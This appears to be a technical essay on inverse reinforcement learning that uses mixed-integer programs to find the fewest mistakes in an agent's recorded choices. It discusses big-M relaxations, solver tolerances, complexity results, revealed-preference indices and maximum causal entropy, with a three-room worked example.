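For any M and ε, the first bound in the table is 6ε/(M + ε), which shrinks towards zero as M grows. The relaxation is almost the same as the slack program that let V(s) exceed the value of the observed move, with the product Mx in place of the slack. The bound here is that program's minimum of 6 divided by 41. The mixed-integer program therefore adds up the sizes of mistakes until branching makes it count them instead.

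The general formula M = 2Rmax/(1 − γ) makes matters worse for patient agents. With Rmax = 2 and ε = 1, the three rooms give:

| γ | M from the general formula | First bound | M from the layout | First bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 0.15 | 3.6 | 1.30 |
| 0.99 | 400 | 0.015 | 3.96 | 1.21 |
| 0.999 | 4,000 | 0.0015 | 3.996 | 1.20 |

The true minimum is 2 in every row. The general M grows without limit as γ approaches 1, while the M from the layout stays below 4.

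The same weakness appears in other programs that use binary variables to switch constraints off. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) reports that big-M models of neural networks often have poor relaxations, which cause weak bounds and slow convergence. *On handling indicator constraints in mixed integer programming* (Belotti, Bonami and colleagues, 2016) studies a problem closer to the inverse reinforcement learning program. The task is to separate two classes of points with a line, and a binary variable for each point lets the program ignore it for a fixed penalty. Within an hour, the solver CPLEX found the best solution to all 23 test problems of 100 points each, but proved optimality for only eight. Its lower bounds for the other 15 were still 14 to 38 per cent too low.

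Couenne, a solver for general non-convex problems, finished 22 of the 23 within an hour. Belotti and colleagues traced its advantage to aggressive bound tightening, which repeatedly recalculates how large each expression can become and shrinks the constants to match. They then built the idea into methods for ordinary mixed-integer solvers, and CPLEX adopted one of them. These solver versions are old, so the times are out of date, but loose constants have the same arithmetic effect in any version.

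### Smaller constants and better starting points

The most direct remedy is a separate M for each state and action. Suppose moves are deterministic, the best action leads to state j and the alternative leads to state i. If an agent in i can walk to j in D steps, it loses at most those D steps compared with an agent already in j. Working through the discounting gives

M(s, a) = 2γRmax (1 − γ^D) / (1 − γ)

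which is never more than 2γD·Rmax. In the three rooms D is 1, which gives 3.6 again. On an open grid, two neighbours of the same square are at most two steps apart, so with γ = 0.99 this M is about 3.9 Rmax instead of 200 Rmax. The argument fails for an action that leads into an absorbing state, because there is no way back, so such actions need the general bound.

For irregular layouts, one can compute the bounds by solving an LP for each state and action that maximises V(s) − Q(s, a) under the relaxed constraints. Each maximum is a valid M. Reducing one M may allow others to be reduced, so repeating the process can tighten the bounds further.

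Most solvers also accept indicator constraints, which state the rule "if z(s, a) = 1, then V(s) ≤ Q(s, a)" directly, so the analyst doesn't have to choose M. They avoid the numerical trouble but don't strengthen the relaxation. If the solver enforces a rule only after fixing its binary variable, the bound is as weak as it would be with an infinitely large M.

A warm start gives the solver an incumbent before the search begins. The slack program from the earlier section can supply one with little computation. Its reward for the three rooms, (−2, 1.22, 1.11), has the optimal policy 1→2, 2→3, 3→2. This reward falls short of the required margin in room 1, but fixing the z variables to that policy leaves an LP whose solution is a valid incumbent with an objective value of 2. That incumbent is already optimal, but it doesn't raise the lower bound, so with M = 40 the solver would still have to prove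 that no reward achieves a lower value.

### Tolerances and small margins

The harm rounding can do depends on how large a violation the solver accepts. By default, the commercial solver Gurobi treats a variable as an integer if it is within 0.00001 of an integer, and allows a constraint to be off by 0.000001, according to its documentation page *Tolerances and User-Scaling*. Both tolerances are absolute, so they do not adjust to the problem's units.

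The solver's tolerance can make a small margin ineffective. Suppose an analyst wants to assume as little as possible about the agent and sets ε = 0.0001 in the three rooms, with Rmax = 2 and M = 40 as before. The relaxed solution then has a fraction of 3ε/(M + ε) in room 3, which is 0.0000075. This is within the tolerance, so the solver may accept the solution of the first LP as a whole-number solution. It would then report that all three recorded moves are correct, with an objective value of 0.000015, although this is impossible. With M = 3.6 this could not happen, because at least one fraction would have to exceed the tolerance.

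For the program to be reliable, ε must be well above M × 0.00001. With the general formula for M, this means well above 0.0002 Rmax at γ = 0.9 and well above 0.02 Rmax at γ = 0.999. Rescaling the rewards does not make this condition easier to meet, since M and ε change together, but it does help with the other tolerance. *Mixed-Integer Optimization for Loopless Flux Distributions in Metabolic Networks* (2025), which uses a similar pair of constants to fix the direction of chemical reactions, recommends an ε larger than the solver's precision. Setting ε = 1 and scaling everything else to match achieves this.

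One can also tighten the whole-number tolerance, which Belotti and colleagues set to zero in their tests. Gurobi warns that a tighter tolerance often slows the solver considerably for limited benefit, and recommends a separate setting that makes the solver work harder to avoid such leaks. Indicator constraints may also give more accurate solutions, but they often take longer to solve.

A second criterion for the reward can cause similar trouble. One way to find the smallest reward among those with the fewest mistakes is to minimise the L1 norm plus a huge multiple of the error count, but Gurobi advises against such multipliers and suggests optimising the two goals in order. For the three rooms, one would first find the minimum error count, which is 2, then hold it there and minimise the norm, which gives the reward (−1.22, 2, −0.11).

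Whatever the settings, the analyst should check the answer outside the solver by solving the MDP for the returned reward and counting the mistakes again. This takes little computation and shows whether the reward explains what the solver reports it does. It cannot detect a lower bound that is wrong because the solver discarded a good branch.

### Satisfying as many inequalities as possible

The difficulty comes from the maximum feasible subsystem problem, which is older than IRL, and not from the Bellman equations. Given a list of linear inequalities that cannot all hold, the problem is to find a solution that satisfies as many as possible. *On the Maximum Feasible Subsystem Problem, IISs and IIS-hypergraphs* (Amaldi, Pfetsch and Trotter, 2002) reports that this is NP-hard. It also reports that an efficient method can always satisfy at least half as many inequalities as the best solution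 does, but that no efficient method can come arbitrarily close to the best unless P = NP.

It is easy to satisfy at least half of the inequalities when each has zero on its right-hand side. Each inequality then holds either for a given vector or for its negative, so one of the two vectors satisfies at least half of them. But this guarantee is of little use for explaining behaviour. If the best reward explains 98 choices out of 100, a reward that explains 49 is within a factor of two, yet it leaves 51 choices to be treated as mistakes instead of 2.

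Minimising the number of violated inequalities has the same optimal solutions as maximising the number satisfied, but is much harder to approximate. *On the approximability of some NP-hard minimization problems for linear systems* (Amaldi and Kann, 1995) shows that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee a result within any fixed factor of the minimum. The problem is NP-hard even when the right-hand sides are all zero.

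This limit also applies to the minimum error count, by an extension of the construction with absorbing items in the previous section. If each of two actions leads to a lottery over the items, the recorded choice implies an inequality between two weighted averages of their values. Up to scale, any inequality whose coefficients sum to zero has this form, and adding one item can make the coefficients of any other inequality sum to zero. A constant on the right-hand side can become the coefficient of another item. The general problem is therefore a special case of finding the minimum error count, so no fast method can guarantee a result within, say, ten times the smallest number of mistakes on every data set.

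Writing the reward as a weighted combination of d features helps mainly when d is small. The n inequalities divide the space of weights into at most about n^d regions, and one can test them all if d is 2 or 3. *The parameterized complexity of some geometric problems in unbounded dimension* (2009) proves that the problem is W[1]-hard in the number of variables, which here is d. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, the exponent of n in the running time must therefore keep growing with d.

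### Contradictory sets instead of big M

One can also count violations without M. An irreducible infeasible subsystem is a set of inequalities that cannot all hold together, but removing any one of them lets the rest hold. To make the whole list satisfiable, one must delete at least one inequality from every such set, so the task becomes a covering problem with only 0/1 variables.

In the three rooms, the recorded moves 1→2, 2→3 and 3→1 form such a set. The corresponding constraint is

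x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1

Adding this constraint to the relaxed program raises the first bound from 0.15 to 2, whatever the value of M, and no branching is needed. For larger problems, one can test a set of recorded choices by checking whether the LP with V ≥ Q and the required margins has a solution. If it has none, at least one of the choices is a mistake. This test can miss some contradictions, although any it finds are real, so these constraints supplement the z variables rather than replace them.

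The number of contradictory sets can be very large. In *Branch-And-Cut for the Maximum Feasible Subsystem Problem*, Pfetsch (2005) counted 1,818,718 of them in a random system of 70 inequalities in five variables. His algorithm generates these sets only as needed and used 2,767 for that system. It also found provably optimal solutions to all 42 classification problems taken from earlier work, 38 of them in under a minute.

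Size was a poor guide to difficulty. In another collection, the algorithm solved a medical data set with 683 points in about two seconds. After five hours on another data set with 194 points, it had a solution with 13 errors and a lower bound of 8.3, while an existing heuristic had found a solution with 10 errors. So an analyst cannot judge from the number of states alone whether a problem is practical to solve.

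Pfetsch considers the big-M formulation generally inefficient, except where the variables have fixed bounds, which can make it tight. On a set of television broadcasting problems, where all variables lie between 0 and 1, the big-M formulation was faster than his own method. This exception partly applies to IRL, because Rmax bounds the rewards and therefore the values. The coefficients in the broadcasting problems range from 10⁻¹¹ to 10¹¹, and without rescaling, rounding errors made the algorithm stop early with a completely wrong answer.

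### Dong and Wang's search

The main experiments on IRL with binary policy variables come from *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They enumerate candidate policies instead of using branch and bound. Dong and Wang choose in advance how many states, η, may have a wrong action. Their algorithm then tries every assignment of actions to every set of η states, leaving the observed policy unchanged elsewhere. Because each candidate is a fixed policy, checking it requires only an LP. The algorithm keeps the feasible candidate closest to the observed policy.

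This has real advantages. It needs no M, and each LP is exact. The cost lies in the number of LPs. With n states and k actions, the loops as printed run through C(n, η) × k^η programs, where C(n, η) is the number of ways to choose η states out of n. For four actions this gives:

| Grid | η = 1 | η = 2 | η = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 100 | 4,800 | 3,238,400 |
| 10 × 10 | 400 | 79,200 | 1.0 billion |
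| 30 × 30 | 3,600 | 6,472,800 | 7.0 trillion |

On the smallest grid with η = 4, only 1,089,526 of the 3,238,400 policies tried are distinct, so about two thirds of the work is repetition. This happens because the inner loops also try the observed action, and so reach policies with fewer than four changes repeatedly. Trying policies with no changes first, then one change, then two, and so on would avoid the repetition. If distance is the only criterion, the search can also stop at the first success. For one or two suspected mistakes, this is probably the simplest exact method.

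### Five tasks on a 5 × 5 grid

The first experiment uses the grid described earlier, where the rewarded corner is absorbing and worth 1. The agent can move in the four compass directions, and with 30 per cent probability it moves in a random direction instead. Dong and Wang took an optimal policy, replaced the action in zero to four states with "down", and gave the algorithm five tasks:

- recover the reward
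- recover two unknown transition probabilities for a move to the right from the second square
- find out which of two hidden squares is blocked
- find out whether the agent's unobserved fourth action is "right" or a diagonal move up and to the right
- recover the reward and the unknown action together.

With up to three corrupted states, the error was zero in all five tasks. With four, the average error in the reward was 0.0035 per square in the two tasks that involved the reward, which adds up to less than 0.09 over the whole grid, compared with a true reward of 1. The error was still zero in the other three tasks. The algorithm recovered an optimal policy in all 25 combinations of task and number of corrupted states.

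These results show that the method can work, but the test was easy. The corrupted states were always the first in the numbering, which starts in the lower-left corner and runs along the bottom row. Moving down from that row presumably pushes the agent against the wall. Since the optimal policy never moves down, the agent returns to the row from above only by accident, and the mistakes hardly affect the values of other squares. The blocked square and the missing action each had only two candidates, so a random guess would have been right half the time.

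Behaviour does not determine a reward's scale, so the exact zeros for the reward also need an explanation. The implementation must have fixed the scale through something that the published program omits.

### A continuous grid

In the second experiment, the agent moves within a unit square. Each action moves it 0.2 in a compass direction, plus a random shift of up to 0.1 along each axis. The reward is 1 in the upper-right region, where both coordinates are at least 0.8, and 0 elsewhere. The discount factor γ is 0.9. Dong and Wang divided the square into a grid and estimated the transition probabilities from 1,000 simulated moves for each cell and action. They modelled the reward as a weighted sum of 25, 100 or 225 bell-shaped functions, depending on the grid. The table gives the average error in the reward per cell.

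| Corrupted states | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.1563 | 0.1563 | 0.1563 | 0.1563 | 0.1571 |
| 20 × 20 | 0.0955 | 0.1125 | 0.1169 | 0.1285 | 0.1383 |
| 30 × 30 | 0.0799 | 0.0915 | 0.0962 | 0.1005 | 0.1074 |

Dong and Wang conclude that the estimates match the structure of the true reward and improve on finer grids. They attribute the improvement mainly to the smaller share of corrupted states. That cannot be the whole reason, because the error also falls from 0.1563 to 0.0799 when no state is corrupted. The larger number of bell-shaped functions is a more likely cause, since 25 wide ones cannot reproduce a sharp-edged square.

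The rewarded region covers 4 per cent of the square on all three grids, so a reward of zero everywhere would have an average error of 0.04. Every entry in the table is about twice that or more. The recovered rewards could still be useful, because a blurred peak in the right corner can lead to good behaviour, while a zero reward cannot. But the error per cell does not measure the behaviour a reward leads to, and the paper reports no comparison of policies for this experiment.

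Dong and Wang call the algorithm fast but give no running times. At one millisecond per LP, the full search with η = 4 would take about 54 minutes on the 5 × 5 grid and about 220 years on the 30 × 30 grid. The results for four corrupted states on the finest grid must come from a smaller η or from a shortcut that the paper does not describe.

The experiments also include no comparison with other methods. Without results from Ng and Russell's linear program or maximum-entropy IRL on the same corrupted policies, we can't tell how much the search for mistakes contributed. The mistakes were so few, and in such unimportant places, that a simpler method might have done nearly as well.

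### Evidence on running times

The closest published solve times for a mixed-integer program with Bellman constraints come from Zhang and Parkes's work on policy teaching. Their times rose from about 20 seconds at 16 states to several minutes at 20, roughly doubling with each additional state. If that trend continued, 25 states would take between one and a half and five hours on their 2008 desktop computer. This estimate is pessimistic for the program here, because theirs has more big-M constraints and both solvers and computers have improved greatly since.

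More recent experiments mostly solve problems without integer variables. The methods of Zhu and colleagues and of Kim and colleagues both handle far more than 25 states, but neither produces a shortest list of mistakes.

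## What the solution reveals about the observed behaviour

Solving the program gives the minimum error count, a list of mistakes, a repaired policy and a reward, but the data do not support all four equally well. For the three rooms with counts 10, 10 and 2, the minimum error count is 2, the listed mistake is the move 3→1, the repaired policy is 1→2, 2→3, 3→2, and the reward is (−2, 1.22, −0.89).

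If the agent's real reward is among those the program allows, the agent made at least two mistakes. The count doesn't measure how large the resulting loss was, but the loss can be bounded. Fixing the z variables at the repaired policy leaves only R and V unknown, so one LP can find the smallest possible loss and another the largest. With ε = 1 and Rmax = 2, the loss from going once from room 3 to room 1 instead of room 2 is between 2 and 2.7.

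The same technique gives a range for each reward. R(1) lies between −2 and −1.22, R(2) between 1.22 and 2, and R(3) between −0.89 and −0.11. These ranges do not overlap, so every optimal solution ranks room 2 first and room 1 last. That ranking is safer to report than the three numbers the solver happened to return.

The repaired policy calls for the most caution in states without recordings. With only the eight short episodes, which stop in room 3, the program must fill in 3→2 to avoid a mistake, so it predicts that the agent would return to room 2. In the two longer episodes, however, the agent goes to room 1 both times. Such predictions depend on the assumption that the recorded choices were correct.

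### The count depends on the rewards allowed

Rewards that can depend on the action can explain any deterministic policy. Setting R = 1 for every observed action and R = 0 for every other action is enough, because each departure from the policy then reduces the reward by exactly 1. The error count is therefore 0 with a margin of 1, whatever the agent did.

More restrictive classes of reward produce conflicts. For the three rooms, the results are:

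| Rewards allowed | Minimum error count | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| One for each room and move | 0 | none |
| One for each room | 2 | 3→1 |
| Only room 3 may have one, ties allowed | 10 | 1→2 or 2→3 |

In the last row, a positive reward makes it wrong to avoid room 3 when leaving room 1, and a negative reward makes it wrong to enter room 3 from room 2.

The definition of a state matters just as much. If a state consists of a room and the number of steps taken so far, no two choices in an episode lead to the same state. A reward for being in room 2 after one step, room 3 after two and room 1 after three then explains all the observed behaviour, even though it depends only on the state.

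A count of zero mistakes is informative only if the allowed rewards could have failed to explain the behaviour. With one reward per room, they can explain six of the eight policies for the three rooms without any mistakes. An agent that chose its policy by tossing a coin once for each room would therefore have a count of zero three times out of four. In larger problems, the analyst can run the program on randomly generated policies with the same visit counts and see how often the mistake count is as low as it is for the real data.

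Medical data show the same dependence. A patient with liver disease and a willing living donor has to decide when to have the transplant. Batun, Schaefer and Roberts (2010), in *Optimal Liver Acceptance Policies for Risk-Sensitive Patients*, modelled this decision as an MDP and compared it with the choices of 468 patients. If patients are assumed to care only about life expectancy, 61 chose the best time and 407 did not. Adding one parameter per patient, a degree of risk aversion, explained another 157 choices and reduced the number of apparent mistakes to 250. Those 250 choices could be optimal only for patients who seek risk.

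### Explanations that tie

Suppose the agent had made each of its three moves ten times. The minimum error count is then 10, and there are three ways to reach it:

| Mistake | Best room | Worst room | A reward that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3→1 | 2 | 1 | (−2, 1.22, −0.89) |
| 2→3 | 1 | 3 | (1.22, −0.89, −2) |
| 1→2 | 3 | 2 | (−0.89, −2, 1.22) |

Each room is the best under one of the three rewards and the worst under another. Averaging them gives −0.56 in every room, and a constant reward explains nothing about the behaviour. The solver returns one of the three rewards without indicating that the others exist.

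One remedy is to list all the optimal explanations. After each solution, add a constraint that at least one of the choices just called mistakes must be correct:

Σ z(s, a) ≥ 1, summed over the choices on the list

The next step is to solve the program again. If the minimum stays the same, the new list is another optimal explanation. If the minimum rises or the program becomes infeasible, the enumeration is complete. The constraint excludes only the old list and longer lists that contain it. The longer lists have higher counts, so it removes no other optimal list. In the three rooms, the first three solutions give the rows of the table, and the fourth attempt is infeasible.

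A remedy that takes less computation is to test one choice at a time by fixing it as correct, solving again and measuring how far the minimum rises. With the original counts of 10, 10 and 2, fixing 3→1 as correct raises the minimum from 2 to 10. The difference of 8 measures how strongly the data favour labelling this move a mistake, since the agent would have to make it eight more times before the explanations tied. With equal counts, the difference is 0. The opposite test is to fix a choice as a mistake. Doing this for 1→2 in the original data also raises the minimum from 2 to 10, so that move is correct in every optimal explanation. These tests are usually easier than the original problem, because the solver can stop as soon as its lower bound exceeds the old minimum.

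### Which choices conflict

When explanations tie, an irreducible infeasible subset is more informative than any single list of mistakes. Fixing every observed choice as correct makes the program infeasible, and the solver can then find a minimal set of constraints that cannot all hold together. In the three-room example, this set contains all three moves regardless of their counts, without identifying any one of them as the mistake.

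The irreducible infeasible subsystem (IIS) that the solver returns can be hard to read because it may include Bellman equations and bounds as well as observed choices. Gurobi's *How do I focus an IIS on actionable model elements* recommends separating the elements a user can act on from those that are fixed. Here, the ones to examine are the observed choices. If the IIS contains none of them, the infeasibility probably comes from the constants, for example an Rmax that is too small for the margin.

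A problem may have many such sets, and Gurobi's *GRBModel.ComputeIIS()* does not necessarily return the smallest. A small set is much easier to present to someone who knows the agent, but finding the smallest is a separate problem from finding the fewest mistakes, as *Lower Bounds for Minimum-Cardinality Infeasible Subsystems in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2026) explains.

Contradictory sets also let a reader check the error count without trusting the solver. If several sets have no choice in common, their mistakes are separate, so adding the smallest possible number of mistakes in each set gives a lower bound on the total. In the three rooms, this bound equals the minimum, but in larger problems it may be lower.

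### The same count in economics

Economists have used a measure of this kind since the 1980s. Revealed-preference theory tests whether a consumer's purchases are consistent with maximising some utility function. Suppose a shopper buys two pears when a pear costs 2 and an apple costs 1, and two apples when the prices are reversed. Each time, the other pair of fruit would have cost half as much. No utility function that increases with every good can explain both purchases, though such a function can explain either one alone.

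The Houtman–Maks index is the largest share of observations that some utility function can explain together, so the shopper's index is 0.5. Houtman and Maks (1985), in *Determining All Maximal Data Subsets Consistent with Revealed Preference*, treated each purchase as a point, with an arrow to every other basket the consumer could have afforded. The task is to delete as few points as possible so that no cycle of arrows remains. Their branch-and-bound algorithm picks a purchase and considers both deleting it and keeping it. When it keeps the purchase, it links the points before that purchase directly to the points after it. The algorithm returns all the smallest sets of deletions, so it finds any tied explanations.

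For an agent with deterministic moves and a free reward for each room, the two problems are the same. Take any list of values V and set

R(s) = V(s) − γ max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The optimal Bellman equation then holds, so V gives the optimal values for this reward. If Rmax is large enough, the program can therefore set the values freely, and each observed move shows only that the agent values the room it entered more than the other rooms it could have entered. The minimum error count is the smallest number of choices one must delete so that the rest fit a consistent ranking of rooms. In the three rooms, the Houtman–Maks index is 20/22, or about 0.91.

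The discount factor therefore does not affect the count, as long as γ is above zero and the bounds on the reward are wide enough. An analyst who is unsure of γ can still trust the count, though not the reward. The count also does not test whether the agent plans ahead, because an agent that cares only about the next room, and likes the rooms in the order of their values, would make the same choices. The formula also works for random transitions, where the agent compares averages of values. If the reward is a combination of a few features, the values can no longer be chosen freely, so the count may depend on γ and may test whether the agent plans ahead.

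Economists also have to rule out indifference, since a constant utility function would explain any purchases. They do this by assuming that more is better, which plays the role of the margin ε. They also measure the size of violations, as the slack program does for MDPs. One such measure shrinks the consumer's budgets until the contradictions disappear. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) instead uses the Houtman–Maks index for its survey data, because counting doesn't require choosing a point towards which budgets should shrink.

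*Consistent subsets* (Heufer and Hjertstrand, 2015) reports that the algorithm from 1985 is too slow for larger data sets and proposes a mixed-integer program instead. *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index* (He and Hu, 2026) gives a formulation without big-M constants that needs only one binary variable per purchase, whereas the number in the best earlier formulation grows with the square of the number of purchases. On 119 simulated data sets with mostly consistent choices, the new program took 33 seconds on average and the earlier one 1,405 seconds, counting runs that reached the one-hour limit as an hour. In one further case, the earlier program reported that 487 of 500 purchases were consistent, with an optimality gap of zero, but the correct number was 486. The earlier program's margin was about 0.0000006, below the solver's tolerance of 0.000001.

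He and Hu's simulations also show how to judge the size of an error count. The table gives the average index for two goods.

| Purchases | Mostly consistent consumer | Random choices |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.947 | 0.523 |
| 500 | 0.888 | 0.446 |
| 1,000 | 0.829 | 0.384 |

More purchases create more opportunities for contradictions, even though the simulated consumer does not become less rational from one row to the next. The share of mistakes is therefore hard to compare between data sets of different sizes, and it is better to compare it with the share that random behaviour produces on a data set of the same size. In an MDP, the relevant size is the number of different choices, not the number of times the agent repeats them.

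### Error, a different goal or missing information

The program shows where the behaviour departs from the best policy under its reward, but not why. *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls a state with a wrong action a "noisy state", which suggests a slip or a recording error. Chan and colleagues name noisy measurements, inconsistent behaviour and unobserved context as possible reasons for a poor fit. The agent that went from room 3 to room 1 may have slipped, or it may have had an errand in room 1 both times. The door to room 2 may also have been locked, in which case the agent had no choice and the error count is 0. As in the task with the blocked square, an incorrect map can make a correct action look wrong.

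Mistakes come from conflicts within a state or between states. The analyst can count the first kind before solving the program by adding up the mistakes that follow from different actions in the same recorded state. Unless the program allows ties, no reward can reduce this number, even if the reward depends on the action. The remaining mistakes come from choices in different states that no allowed reward can reconcile. In the three rooms, all the mistakes are of this second kind, so a richer class of rewards can remove them.

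Conflicts within a state are a typical sign of missing information. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who choose treatment A for patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and treatment B for the others. If the data omit blood pressure, all patients look the same. Ordinary IRL may then produce a reward that favours B, so that a quarter of the decisions count as errors. For 100 patients, the error count would be 25, and adding blood pressure to the state would reduce it to 0.

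Benac and colleagues ask how much information would have to be missing for the recorded behaviour to be optimal. They first fit an ordinary reward to the data and hold it fixed. They then give each episode its own adjustments to that reward, concentrated around certain points in the state space, and penalise their total size. They use the size of the remaining adjustments to measure how much information may be missing.

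One test used simulated agents that turned left or right at a fork depending on a hidden variable. Ordinary IRL predicted 68 per cent of the actions near the fork, and the adjustments raised this to 99.6 per cent. The average size of the adjustments was 1.2 for one hidden variable with two values, 1.1 when the same variable governed two forks, and 2.7 when each fork had its own variable. The size therefore grew with the amount of hidden information, not with the number of decisions it affected. In records of patients treated for low blood pressure in intensive care, the size was 13.7 when the method could use only the time, 13.6 with some weakly predictive measurements added, and 5.6 with all recorded measurements.

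This is good evidence that the measure responds to missing information. But the measure cannot show that information is missing, because the method assumes that the experts acted almost optimally. The method would also need large adjustments to fit the behaviour of a clinician who made frequent random errors. It would need them too for a clinician who pursued a different aim with some patients, because the adjustments are changes to the reward. Benac and colleagues acknowledge that whether to blame the doctors or the data depends on which of them one trusts more.

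Studies of liver transplants show how much depends on that choice. *Are Living-Donor Liver Transplants Timed to Maximize Life Expectancy?* (2008) compared 387 patients with an MDP that maximises life expectancy. About 85 per cent had the transplant at an earlier stage of the disease than was optimal in the model, and the average loss of life expectancy was about 1,310 days. The study concluded that many transplants happen too early, but that quality of life might explain part of the difference.

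Erkin, Bailey and colleagues (2010), in *Eliciting Patients' Revealed Preferences*, instead assumed that a patient's decision was optimal and, starting from life expectancy, looked for the value of each state of health that would make it so. For a patient who had an early transplant, the values after the operation stayed the same, while those before it fell. This may mean that a year with the disease was worth less to the patient than a year after the transplant or, as Erkin and colleagues suggest, that the patient wanted the waiting to end. Their method could not have found a mistake because it required the decision to be optimal, and the 2008 study had fixed the goal in advance, so it could not have found a different one. The minimum error count allows both the reward and the list of mistakes to vary, but it still needs a rule for trading one against the other.

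### Why behaviour and simplicity are not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that we cannot find that rule by looking for the simplest explanation of the behaviour. They describe an agent by a reward and a planner, which is any function that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's rationality and biases. An observer who knows the policy completely then looks for a planner and a reward that together produce it.

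The observed behaviour alone does not rule out any reward, because for any policy there is a planner that ignores its reward and outputs that policy. Observing the agent in more environments does not necessarily help, because the planner can be irrational in those as well.

Preferring simple explanations does not rule out the absurd ones, because some of them are also very simple. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so any explanation that fits also contains a description of the policy. A few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the explanations in the table, so none of them can be much longer than the shortest explanation that fits. The right-hand column shows which part of the mixed-integer program excludes them.

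| Planner | Reward | Excluded by |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the policy regardless of reward | 0 everywhere | the margin ε |
| Takes the largest immediate reward | 1 for each action in the policy | rewards that depend only on states |
| Takes the smallest immediate reward | −1 for each action in the policy | rewards that depend only on states |

A realistic account of a person is probably longer, because it has to specify each bias and its strength. Armstrong and Mindermann mention experiments in which irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay, more so for chocolate than for wine. Their claim that realistic accounts are longer is a conjecture, supported by examples and by the long failure to find a simple theory of human irrationality. The proof that the absurd explanations are among the simplest depends on using a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any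 chosen explanation short.

Even a sensible explanation has a mirror image that is about as simple, in which the reward has the opposite sign and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. Both produce the same behaviour. In the solution with one mistake for the three rooms, the agent likes room 2 and errs in room 3. In the mirror image, the reward is (2, −1.22, 0.89), and the agent dislikes room 2 but makes the wrong move in rooms 1 and 2. The two descriptions are almost equally long, but their error counts are 2 and 20.

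Minimising the error count thus adds the assumption that the agent's recorded choices are optimal as often as the allowed rewards permit. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative, because it concerns what counts as rational and no observation can establish it. It is reasonable when the agent's errors are occasional slips, but not when they come from a systematic bias. Consider an agent that likes room 3 best and room 2 least, but has never noticed the door from room 1 to room 3. It makes the same mistake in all ten episodes, yet the program counts the two moves from room 3 to room 1 as the errors and assigns room 2 the highest reward. A thousand more episodes in the same proportions would only make that result look better supported. If the analyst learns about the unnoticed door and removes it from the model, the error count drops to 0 and room 3 gets the highest reward.

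## The maximum-entropy method on the same data

The mixed-integer program counts every mistake equally, however much reward the agent loses by it. Maximum-entropy IRL uses an exponential rule for choices, which makes mistakes that lose more reward less likely, and searches for the reward function that makes the recordings most likely. Ziebart and colleagues introduced the method in 2008 and derived the rule from a condition on the agent's average behaviour.

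### Matching feature counts

The maximum-entropy method models the reward as a weighted sum of features, R(s) = Σ θᵢφᵢ(s). In the three rooms, each room has a feature that is 1 in that room and 0 elsewhere, so each weight is that room's reward, and the feature counts of an episode are the numbers of visits to each room. The method requires the expected feature counts to equal the average counts in the recordings. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, justify this requirement by showing that expected reward is linear in the feature counts, so behaviour that matches them earns as much as the agent did, whatever the true weights are.

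Many kinds of behaviour usually match the counts. The principle of maximum entropy selects the most random of them, the one with the highest entropy −Σ P log P, because any other choice would add structure that the data do not require. In the 2008 version, P is a distribution over whole paths. Let f(τ) be the feature counts of path τ. Giving the matching constraint the multipliers θ, and the condition that probabilities sum to 1 the multiplier μ, then setting the derivative for each path to zero, yields

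−log P(τ) − 1 + θ·f(τ) + μ = 0

and therefore

P(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. If θ holds the reward weights, θ·f(τ) is the total reward along the path. Two paths with the same total are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a path e ≈ 2.7 times as likely. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that the method correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the routes taken by Pittsburgh taxi drivers in data held back for testing.

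### Random transitions and causal entropy

The formula assumes deterministic moves. With random transitions, the obvious extension multiplies each path's weight by the probability of its transitions, which makes the modelled agent reckless. Suppose an agent can choose between a certain reward of 1 and a gamble that yields 5 or −5 with equal probability. The certain path has weight e ≈ 2.7, and the two gambling paths together have weight (e⁵ + e⁻⁵)/2 ≈ 74. The model therefore predicts that the agent gambles 96 per cent of the time, although the gamble is worth 0 on average. If a real agent gambled only 27 per cent of the time, an analyst using this model would infer that winning is worth about 0.7 instead of 5.

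The error arises because the entropy of a path includes the randomness of the environment, which the agent does not control. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls this part "bonus entropy". Ziebart's 2010 version uses causal entropy, which adds up only the randomness of the agent's choices:

H(π) = E[ −Σ γ^t log π(a_t | s_t) ]

"Causal" means that each choice may depend on the past but not on later outcomes, as *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) explains.

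The new policy follows from one small problem per state. With the values of later states held fixed, the agent chooses probabilities that maximise Σ π(a | s)[Q(s, a) − log π(a | s)]. At the maximum, Q(s, a) − log π(a | s) must be the same for every action. Calling this common number V(s) gives the policy

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

and, because the probabilities sum to 1, the soft Bellman equations

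Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ over a of exp Q(s, a)

The first equation is the familiar one, and the second replaces the maximum over actions with a smooth version. With k actions, the smooth version is at least as large as the maximum and exceeds it by at most log k. In the gambling example, the Q-values are 1 and 0, so the agent gambles with probability 1/(1 + e), or 27 per cent. The two versions are the same when transitions are deterministic, as *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes for undiscounted problems with a fixed number of steps.

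These equations remove the degeneracy of the zero reward. With R = 0 in all three rooms, every value is log 2/(1 − 0.9), or 6.93, and the agent chooses each of its two actions with probability 1/2 at each step. The recordings can contradict this prediction, so the method needs no margin ε.

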